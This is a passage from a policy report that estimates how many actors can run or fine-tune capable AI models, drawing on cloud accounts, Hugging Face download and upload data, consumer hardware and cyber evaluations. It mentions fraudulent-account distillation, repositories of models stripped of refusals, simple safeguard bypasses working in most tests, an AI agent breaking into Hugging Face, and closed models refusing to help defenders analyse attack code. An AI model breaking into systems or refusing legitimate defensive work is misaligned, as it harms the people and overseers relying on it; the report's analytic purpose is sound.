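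### Accounts at companies that sell access to models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have records of customers who use their models without renting chips. These records are the obvious source for counting customers with filtered access, but the number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of actors behind them.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude. If Anthropic is right, counting accounts would have overstated the number of developers by a factor of about 8,000.

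The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so most would not have stood out on their own. Anthropic said it linked them through shared internet addresses and other technical traces. It also said that one service that resells access ran a network of more than 20,000 accounts at once, which mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic competes with all three developers, and outsiders can't check its evidence. But even if it named the wrong companies, thousands of accounts evidently had only a few organizers.

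This case also gives some reason for optimism about customer records. A provider that looks for common control can merge accounts that a simple list would count separately. Finding these links is easier after a large campaign than when one person has two or three accounts.

A more reliable source would be the list of customers a company has approved for a less restricted model, such as OpenAI's approved security users. The company has to identify these customers, so the list should have few duplicates. But it may include an organization without showing how many of its employees have access.

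### Privacy, law and cost

The cloud industry objected strongly to the 2024 proposal, and its legal argument could apply to any similar rule. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers of computing services can tell the government about their customers without a subpoena or another legal order. SIIA argues that the restriction covers names, addresses and means of payment, which the training-run reports would have included. It adds that continuously recording customers' internet addresses would require a court order, and that a presidential order can't override a law passed by Congress.

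BIS relied on emergency economic powers that Congress had given the president. Courts never had to decide between the two positions, because the proposal did not become a rule. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a specific exception. The act probably would not prevent a provider from reporting only how many customers had passed a threshold, since a total doesn't identify anyone.

If providers reported only their total number of customers, a developer that rents from three providers would be counted three times. To avoid this, providers could all use the same secret formula to turn their customers' tax numbers into codes. An independent body could then match the codes and remove duplicates without learning any names. The 2024 proposal encouraged providers to develop privacy-protecting ways to share data, though for the purpose of detecting cyberattacks. The codes would not expose shell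 companies, which have their own tax numbers, unless providers also included the beneficial owners.

The two sides disagree less about privacy than they seem to. Egan and Heim would monitor use through billing records and the customer's order, which providers already have. Their identity checks would collect new details, including the owners' home addresses and dates of birth, but Egan and Heim expect customers to have this information ready because banks also ask for it. SIIA asks that any duty depend only on technical facts that providers can see, and objects mainly to questions about training methods and security. A rule limited to identity, chip-hours and cluster type would answer much of this criticism and still provide nearly all the information needed for a count.

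Some providers would prefer to rely on what customers tell them, and i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposes letting them accept a customer's own certification about its AI models. Customers know far more than providers about what they are training, so honest certifications would improve the count, but a provider would have little chance of catching a false one unless it also compared the certification with the number of chip-hours the customer used.

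SIIA estimates that the identity checks could cost the industry $2.5 billion a year, about 15 times the top of BIS's range. It assumes that cloud companies would spend the same share of revenue as American banks, 5.2%. This is probably much too high, because banks also have to monitor enormous numbers of payments and report suspicious ones. The cost also depends on the threshold for checking a customer. Checking only the few customers who rent millions of chip-hours would be cheap, but verifying every foreign customer could be a serious burden for a small provider.

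Another objection is that the checks would not stop criminals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the government to consider a finding that know-your-customer rules are costly and do little to reduce abuse at scale. SIIA expects attackers to use false identities or have someone else open the account. These are reasonable criticisms of a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks, since a hacker may need only one cheap server. They apply less to counting large developers, because most are established companies with no reason to hide, and spending millions of dollars under a false name for months is difficult.

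A harder problem is that customers can leave. SIIA warns that foreign companies, including legitimate ones that dislike the paperwork, may move to providers outside the United States or to less secure machines of their own. Egan and Heim share some of this concern. They oppose a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They want other countries to adopt the same standards, as many have for banks. If the United States acted alone and many customers left, American officials would know more about the remaining customers but might know less about the total number of developers.

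## Download and upload data for open-weight models

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home never becomes a cloud customer and has no duty to register. The best public records of such people come from the websites that host open-weight models. The largest, Hugging Face, had 13 million users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), and more than 3 million public models by December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The site publishes a download count for each model, but this is a count of requests to its servers, and one person can make thousands.

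### What the counter records

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for only certain files, to avoid counting one copy dozens of times. By default it uses config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure. Every request for that file adds one download, even if the request only asks for details about the file. A program that checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore add a download without downloading any weights.

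The download count on a model's page covers the past 30 days, and the site also keeps an all-time total. That total isn't fully reliable either. A running total should never fall, but in July 2026 a user reported on the site's forum that this one sometimes fell from one day to the next (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*).

Hugging Face doesn't remove repeat requests by the same user from its model download counts. For datasets, it counts everything one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The model counter can also miss real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, one developer reported that no downloads registered until he added a dummy settings file.

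The number of downloads can be much higher or lower than the number of actors, as two hypothetical cases show. If a software company tests its product 50 times a day, and each test starts four new machines that each download the same model, that one actor produces 50 × 4 × 30 = 6,000 downloads in 30 days. If a university downloads the model once and puts it in a folder from which 5,000 staff and students can copy it, that one download could represent as many as 5,000 actors.

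Software often downloads models automatically. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that helps software search text. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report by Hugging Face. That is about 85 downloads a second, or 119 for each of the site's 13 million users, so nearly all the downloads must be automatic.

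### Three studies of the site

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, removed many of these repeats. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of all downloads. Their total is 2.2 billion in one part of the paper and 1.7 billion in another. Either way, the raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in seven months of 2026 is at least 70% of their total for every model over five years. Traffic has grown since then, but repeat requests probably explain much of the difference.

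This method still counts a person 365 times if they load a model every day for a year. Old software also keeps downloading outdated models that hardly anyone uses, so for most of their results Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

They also divided downloads by the developer's country, so a student in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model adds to China's share. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. Models from unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%, and those from international or online groups had 23.8%. Hugging Face's own report, using a different measure, gives Chinese models 41% of downloads over a year. Neither figure helps locate the people who hold copies. When a reader asked for downloads by the downloader's region,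 Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, replied that Hugging Face doesn't offer that data.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models and leaves out the small search and classification models that dominate Hugging Face's totals. It comes from the ATOM Project, which argues for more American open-weight models. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures from November 2023. They removed unusual spikes from these figures, and since July 2025 they have recorded every model's total daily. By March 2026, the tracked models from China had 1.15 billion downloads, those from the United States 723 million and those from Europe 163 million.

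Together these come to about 2.04 billion downloads, six times the total a year earlier, though the same report also gives a total of more than 3 billion for the tracked models. The number of actors almost certainly grew much more slowly. Hugging Face's user accounts roughly doubled in 2025, so most of the sixfold rise probably came from more downloads per user. Using downloads to measure spread would have overstated its speed about threefold.

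*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) links fine-tuned models to the models their makers started from, forming family trees that cover 1.86 million models. The trees vary widely in size and shape, and models in the same family tend to share traits. The trees are useful when a model turns out to be dangerous, because its descendants may have the same ability under different names. A count of people who hold the original would miss those who hold only a descendant.

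### Downloads of the most capable models

Total downloads are little help in counting dangerous actors, because most are downloads of tiny models. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. Download figures for individual large models are more useful. The figures below come from Lambert and Brand and from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models.

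| Model | Developer | Downloads | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 million | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 16.0 million | May 2026 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot | 11.7 million | May 2026 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit version) | Z.ai | 7.9 million | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 3.8 million | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 410,100 | about a week after its release in September 2026 |
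| K2-Horizon-375B | IFM | 1,200 | within days of its release in September 2026 |

GLM-5.3 is among the strongest open-weight models. It solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, according to 凤凰网. The same article cites Hugging Face's finding that, on some benchmarks, leading open-weight models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later.

These download counts are too high to equal the number of actors who run the models. If each download of DeepSeek-R1 had gone to a different actor with a server of eight H100s, those actors would have needed 198 million chips, about ten times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Some people run R1 on less hardware, but they generally use compressed versions, which other accounts publish and the site counts separately.

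Similarly, if each actor caused ten downloads of GLM-5.3 on average, 41,000 actors downloaded it in the first week. If the average was 100, only 4,100 did. The public data are not enough to determine which estimate is closer.

Lambert and Brand compare models of different sizes and ages by dividing each model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. After 30 days, GLM-5 had 20.2 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. This ratio is a good measure of relative popularity, but it can't be converted into a number of people because it doesn't remove repeat downloads.

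### Counting the people who publish fine-tunes

Uploads are better evidence of skill than downloads, because whoever made a fine-tuned model has shown that they can fine-tune. Each fine-tuned model on the site is linked to an account, so the number of distinct uploaders gives a lower bound on the number of actors able to fine-tune.

Hugging Face's reports, however, mostly count models. The largest family is derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, with 180 to 210 more added each day. At that rate, the total would have reached 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November, and 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000. In August, Fortune (2026) published Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives under its usual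 definition but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen label.

Many derivatives involve no training. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the August total includes them, at most about 123,000 derivatives were fine-tunes. That would mean about 61,000 uploaders if each published an average of two, or about 12,000 if the average were ten.

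Nobody has to guess the average, because the account name is part of each model's public address. An analyst could:

1. List every model that names a Qwen model, or one of its descendants, as its starting point.
2. Remove format conversions, exact copies and models that almost nobody has downloaded.
3. Collect the account names and merge any that clearly have the same owner.
4. Count the names that remain, separately for small and large models.

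The first step requires tracing each model back to the original, because people often start from someone else's copy. Unsloth, a community account that publishes versions of popular models prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name only Unsloth as the source.

The second step matters because spam and copies would raise the count above the true number of people who can fine-tune. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads, and they exclude models repackaged for home use. Even so, they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

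Larger models take more hardware and skill to fine-tune, so the count for large models would be much smaller. That count is the relevant one for most dangers.

The result would still be a low estimate. Many engineers may share one company account, and businesses rarely publish models they have trained on their own data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a crime has a reason to keep it private.

### Models without safety training

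Some uploaders publish models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of such models, about 0.4% of the 2 million on Hugging Face at the time. More than half use the GGUF format. The top 5% of providers account for over 60% of the downloads.

The figure of 8,608 is a count of repositories, so it includes several versions of the same model and several models from the same account. It probably leaves out models whose descriptions don't mention the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, says the biggest barrier to research on the models is finding them at scale. Most are also missing from official registries.

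Far fewer people can make a model that won't refuse requests than can use one. If 400 accounts publish such models and each has 1,000 separate downloaders, up to 400,000 people have one, but only 400 actors have shown they can produce one. Removing the largest providers would reduce new downloads but wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

Model refusals can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, closed models would not analyze the attack code, according to The AI Wire, and the site's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

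### Which way the errors go

| Source of error | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Automated tests and services fetch the same model again and again | Too high |
| A program checks a file without downloading the weights | Too high |
| Someone copies a folder that holds several GGUF versions, and each one counts | Too high |
| Many people share one downloaded copy | Too low |
| People use ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, or another mirror | Too low |
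| People pass the files on directly, for example on a hard drive | Too low |
| The counter doesn't recognize the model's files | Too low |
| People keep their fine-tunes private | Too low, for counts of uploaders |

Some of these errors can be roughly estimated. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) that Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion on all platforms since its first release. The difference of about 1 billion includes Hugging Face downloads from before 2026, so if Alibaba's figure is right, adding other platforms would raise the count by about half at most. That error is small compared with the error from automated systems, one of which can cause thousands of downloads.

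For small models, downloads greatly outnumber actors. The chip calculation for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the same is very likely true of the largest models, though fewer automated tests use them. This is less certain for a model that spreads mainly outside Hugging Face. Someone who wants to avoid attention can get it from a friend or a file-sharing network, and the actors who matter most may be the most likely to do this.

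Some popular models have relatively few downloads because people use them through a provider. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, made up 27.2% of the leading open models' traffic on the service OpenRouter a month later, without comparable downloads on Hugging Face. Those users don't hold the weights, so they count as customers of providers. Download data also doesn't show which copies are running. Internet scans can find some of them, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 exposed machines running open models.

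Coding agents are a newer source of error because they search Hugging Face, download models and upload new ones for their users. Hugging Face reports that they have made tens of millions of requests, and it publishes each agent program's monthly share of this traffic. One person with a hundred agents could look like a hundred downloaders, and a single account could produce thousands of fine-tunes if its agents publish what they train.

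### Better data and its cost in privacy

Hugging Face already collects most of the data needed for a better count. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, large organizations can pay for a record of every request for their own models. Each line gives the time, model, type of request, country, region or city, and the program that made the request. It also includes a code for the user's account or, if the user hasn't logged in, their internet address. A publisher such as Z.ai could use these records to exclude automated checks and count the distinct codes behind GLM-5.3's 410,100 downloads.

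Counting the codes would remove most repeats but add smaller errors. Everyone at a university may share one internet address and be counted as one user. A person who downloads from home, work and a café without logging in would be counted as three.

Combining details in the records could identify users, even though the codes don't contain names and Hugging Face calls them non-reversible. If a user's code stays the same over time, anyone with the records can see everything that user downloaded from the publisher. In a small town, a time and a city may be enough to identify someone, and downloading a model that lacks safety training could look suspicious even if the person had a good reason. Hugging Face is more cautious in *Download Analytics*, which shows an organization's managers how much data each member has downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which files.

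Publishing totals would avoid most of this risk. For each large model, the site could give the number of distinct downloaders per month by country, leaving out any country with fewer than 50. It could also add a small random number to each total, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was included. An error of ten either way would hardly matter in a total of 40,000. Longpre and colleagues have already published weekly totals from the internal logs without retaining anyone's identity, and they gave countries only for organizations, not for individual uploaders.

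Some improvements would involve almost no intrusion on users. Hugging Face could publish the number of requests from coding agents as well as their shares, separate checks from real transfers, and report how many accounts have published a fine-tune in each size class. Other sites, such as ModelScope, could release the same totals. Adding the totals together would still double-count people who use two sites, and finding the overlap would require the sites to compare users, which is much more intrusive.

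A stricter option is to require people to identify themselves before they download a model. Some publishers already have similar requirements. Meta, for example, makes users accept conditions or share information before downloading its Llama models. Extending the rule to every capable model would produce a list of names instead of an estimate, but it would also end anonymous access for researchers, journalists and people living under repressive governments. The list would still be incomplete, because anyone on it could pass a copy to someone who isn't, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

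## Privately held machines that can run or fine-tune a model

Running a downloaded model requires a machine with enough memory to hold it. Counting the machines with that much memory gives an estimate of how many actors could run the model, wherever they got the weights.

### The memory rule

A model runs at a reasonable speed only if its weights fit in the machine's fast memory. The space they take depends on how many weights (also called parameters) there are and how precisely the machine stores each one:

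memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A 16-bit number takes two bytes. Users can round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with only a small loss of quality. At 4 bits:

70 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB

1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

Real files are slightly larger because they also contain the information needed to undo the rounding. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per weight, which raises the two totals to 38 GB and 540 GB. It also sets aside 2 GB for other software and about 7 GB for the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. A 32 GB graphics card then has room for about 40 billion weights.

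That cache holds 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the cache grows to about 16 GB and the same card holds only about 25 billion weights.

The table applies the 8,000-token allowance to machines that an actor could buy or rent. The prices are from 2025.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti graphics card | 16 GB | about 12 billion weights | $429 |
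| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | about 40 billion | under $2,500 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop | 128 GB | about 200 billion | $3,999 |
| Apple Mac Studio desktop, largest version | 512 GB | about 900 billion | about $9,500 |
| Rented server with eight H100s | 640 GB | about 1.1 trillion | about $1,150 a day |

Buyers probably pay more in late 2026, since TechRadar describes an "ever-worsening RAM crisis". A model with 70 billion weights needs two RTX 5090s or one DGX Spark. A model with a trillion weights is slightly too large for the Mac Studio but fits on the rented server. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so it needs about 1,500 GB of memory, or three of these servers.

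Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights but uses 40 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The selection changes from token to token, so the machine still has to hold all 744 billion in memory, which takes about 400 GB. The model runs faster, though, because the chip reads only about 22 GB of weights for each token. A desktop whose memory delivers 800 GB a second can generate at most about 37 tokens a second, compared with two if the model used every weight.

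An owner can get around these memory limits by keeping part of a model in slower memory or rounding the weights more coarsely, but Epoch AI notes that this usually greatly reduces speed or quality.

### How many people own a suitable machine

The best public data on home computers come from Valve, which runs the game store Steam and surveys its users' hardware every month. In July 2026, according to TechRadar, 36% of the surveyed machines had a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory, and 47% had one with 8 GB or less. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021. If the July shares apply to all of them:

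132 million × 0.36 ≈ 48 million machines

The true figure could be much lower. The share of surveyed machines with exactly 16 GB cards rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9% in July 2026. Among 132 million users, that would mean about 25 million more people with such a card in less than a year. This is hard to believe, because manufacturers shipped only about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024. HotHardware also suspects a quirk in how Steam samples machines, because older and cheaper cards dominate the rest of the survey. If the 16 GB share were still 6.8% and the share for larger cards were as reported in July, the total would be about 22 million.

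Other results also suggest that the survey is unreliable from month to month. Khan reported in early 2026 that the RTX 5070 went from 2.87% of machines to 9.42% in a single month (*Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*). By July no card had more than 3.88%, so most of that jump had disappeared. Valve has also admitted that the survey misreported the memory of some cards (NewMaxx, 2026, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*).

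Participation in the survey is voluntary, and Valve publishes percentages rather than numbers of machines, as tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* explains. The sample consists of gamers, who tend to own better graphics cards than the general public. It mostly misses office workstations, university servers and Macs bought for work. Those are fewer, but they include many of the machines with enough memory for a large model.

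Shipment figures don't depend on who answers a survey. If manufacturers shipped 35 million desktop cards a year and each lasted five years, about 175 million would be in use. Applying Steam's low and high shares gives 30 million to 63 million cards with at least 16 GB. This is only a partial check, because it still uses Steam's memory shares. Counting cards that are still in warehouses, or several cards in one machine, makes the total too high, while leaving out laptops and Macs makes it too low.

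Both methods suggest that tens of millions of machines can run a model with about 12 billion weights. The number falls quickly for larger models. If one Steam user in 200 had a 32 GB card, about 660,000 people could run a model with 40 billion weights. Far fewer own a machine with the 400 GB that GLM-5.2 needs, but anyone with about $1,150 can rent one for a day. The number of privately owned machines is therefore a poor guide to how many actors could run the strongest open-weight models.

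Small models are practical to run on consumer graphics cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four models with 8 billion to 27 billion weights on three current Nvidia cards, in 79 configurations. The tests covered work that small businesses might do, such as answering questions from documents and serving many users at once.

### From the frontier to a home computer

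In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on one consumer graphics card take to match the best model of any size. It plotted the top scores over time for both groups, fitted a straight line to each, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
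| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two models | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarized this as a lag of 6 to 12 months, which is the spread across the four tests. Its 90% intervals are for the slopes of the lines, not the lag. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

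As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings on the subject, included no newer version of this estimate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough update to early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which would fit on an RTX 5090. It scored 145, with an interval of 141 to 151. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147. The lag was therefore about 10 to 12 months, close to the top of the older range, although the wide interval means it could be much shorter.

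If the lag is still about that long, the best models that run on home computers in December 2026 match closed models from around the start of the year. Those closed models came before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. By early 2027, home computers would be able to run models that match those two.

Osman (2026) expects a longer wait. The conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performs like closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so home computers would trail closed models by about two years. This is one speaker's prediction, but the longer lag is plausible for cyberattacks because they take many steps and a lot of text, which uses up memory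 on a small card.

For planning, a lag of one to two years seems reasonable for an actor who uses only one home graphics card. An actor willing to buy a larger desktop or rent a server can use the best open-weight models as soon as they come out.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier when the open-weight model was required to have a strictly higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

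Epoch AI thinks its method may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because companies sometimes keep their best closed models private and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models* measured this second effect with 17 tests. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

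Estimates from later in 2026 are in a similar range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days until an open-weight model reached an earlier frontier score. As of December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind. It was released in September.

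Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Two open-weight models with earlier frontier scores | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 to 6 months |
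| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag in general ability grew from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Differences in the tests and models used could account for both changes. Six to seven months is the best current figure for counting actors with dangerous cyber abilities, because it is recent and directly measures the lag in those abilities.

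### Dangerous abilities that open-weight models have reached

The clearest evidence concerns cyberattacks. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner doesn't want. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Five months later, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

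Fasano and colleagues published this work through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But independent tests support the main finding. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

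Attacking a whole network requires longer planning than writing one exploit. A full attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

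Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately left open for attackers. A single success there shows that the model can sometimes attack a small, badly protected company if someone gives it access to the network, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

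These attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that one run on The Last Ones, capped at 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the closed Claude models it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much less successful, so the gap in cost per useful result may be smaller.

All of these tests concern cyberattacks. AISI cautions that its results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so they can't show whether open-weight models have crossed a danger threshold for biological weapons.

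### Model servers visible on the internet

While surveys and shipment figures count machines that could run a model, internet scans find some that already do. SentinelLABS, a security research group, worked with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, to look for machines running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to others, sometimes by mistake. A scanner can then send a request to the machine's address and identify Ollama from the reply.

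Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,000 hosts (machines that answer at an internet address) in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, kept reappearing and accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts were configured to let a model use tools, for example to run code or contact outside systems.

About 53,000 of the hosts, slightly over 30%, were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Other countries with the most hosts included the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. These are the locations of the machines, and the people who control them may be elsewhere.

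Even a perfect count of hosts would not give the number of actors, because one company can own hundreds of hosts and a hundred employees can share one. A home internet connection's address may change, which could make one machine look like several over 293 days. Strangers can also use an exposed host without the owner's knowledge, so it may serve actors who own no suitable machine.

The scan also can't show how many people run models privately, because nobody has a reliable figure for the share of machines that are exposed. If one Ollama machine in ten were exposed, the total would be 1.75 million, and if one in a thousand were, it would be an implausible 175 million. Machines running other programs would add to the total. The 23,000 persistent hosts are therefore better evidence of how much computing power strangers can use than of how many actors can run a model.

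Most of the hosts probably run small models, since most machines have too little memory for large ones. To help count dangerous actors, a scan would have to record which model each host offers and keep only the hosts whose models are large enough to meet a stated threshold for danger.

### What fine-tuning costs

An actor who can run a model can often fine-tune it too. The earlier formula for training compute also applies to fine-tuning, but it counts only the weights used for each token.

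Suppose an actor has 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each (100 million tokens in total) and gets 20% of an H100's peak speed. The table uses the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour.

| Model size | H100-hours | Chip rental | Memory to change every weight | Memory for the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 7 | $16 | 130 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 27 | $63 | 510 GB | 17 GB |
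| 70 billion | 58 | $137 | 1,100 GB | 38 GB |
| 744 billion, 40 billion used per token (GLM-5.2) | 33 | $78 | 12,000 GB | 400 GB |

Memory limits fine-tuning more than computation does. Changing every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the training software also stores corrections and running averages. GLM-5.2 would therefore need about 19 servers with eight H100s each. A common alternative keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains a small set of additional ones. This takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, so a 32 GB card may be enough for a model with 32 billion weights, and a single server may be enough for GLM-5.2.

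The figure for GLM-5.2 is the least certain because large models are harder to train efficiently. At 5% of peak speed, the run would take 133 chip-hours and cost about $310 at the contract price, or $800 at Amazon's short-term price of about $6 per chip-hour.

Real projects can cost much more than these minimum prices. The 38-hour project with an 8-billion-weight model used 304 chip-hours, about 45 times the table's figure for a model of that size. The project that adapted a 70-billion-weight model to Southeast Asian languages used 76,000 chip-hours, about 1,300 times the corresponding figure. Costs rise when an actor trains on more text, has the model generate answers for grading, or repeats failed attempts. Teaching a model an ability it lacks usually takes far more training than changing its style or weakening its refusals.

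Almost anyone can afford to make small changes to a model. Someone with a suitable graphics card pays mainly for electricity, and someone without one can rent a chip for an evening. The number of people able to do this kind of fine-tuning therefore depends mostly on how many have the skill.

### Skill, intent and hidden machines

Most owners of a 16 GB graphics card bought it to play games. Suppose 30 million people own one, 2% know how to run a model on it, and a tenth of those can fine-tune. Then 600,000 people could run a small model immediately, and 60,000 of them could fine-tune one. The percentages are invented to illustrate how much the count depends on skill, which hardware data don't measure. Free programs can now run a small model with a few clicks, so many of the other owners could learn within an afternoon and belong in a count of latent capability.

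Hardware data don't measure intent either. A criminal group may not need to buy a machine, since it can rent a server or use someone else's exposed host.

A computer that never connects to the internet won't appear in internet scans or the Steam survey, although its sale may be counted in shipment totals. People keep machines offline for secrecy, but also to protect medical records or trade secrets. A government laboratory or a careful criminal could run GLM-5.3 on a few offline servers without being detected by any method described here. A household survey asking people whether they had ever run a model on their own computer would improve the estimate for ordinary users, but it would be least reliable for those with something to hide.

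## Combining incomplete lists into one estimate

Every source misses some actors and counts others more than once. The delay in this table is how long a new actor usually takes to appear in a source.

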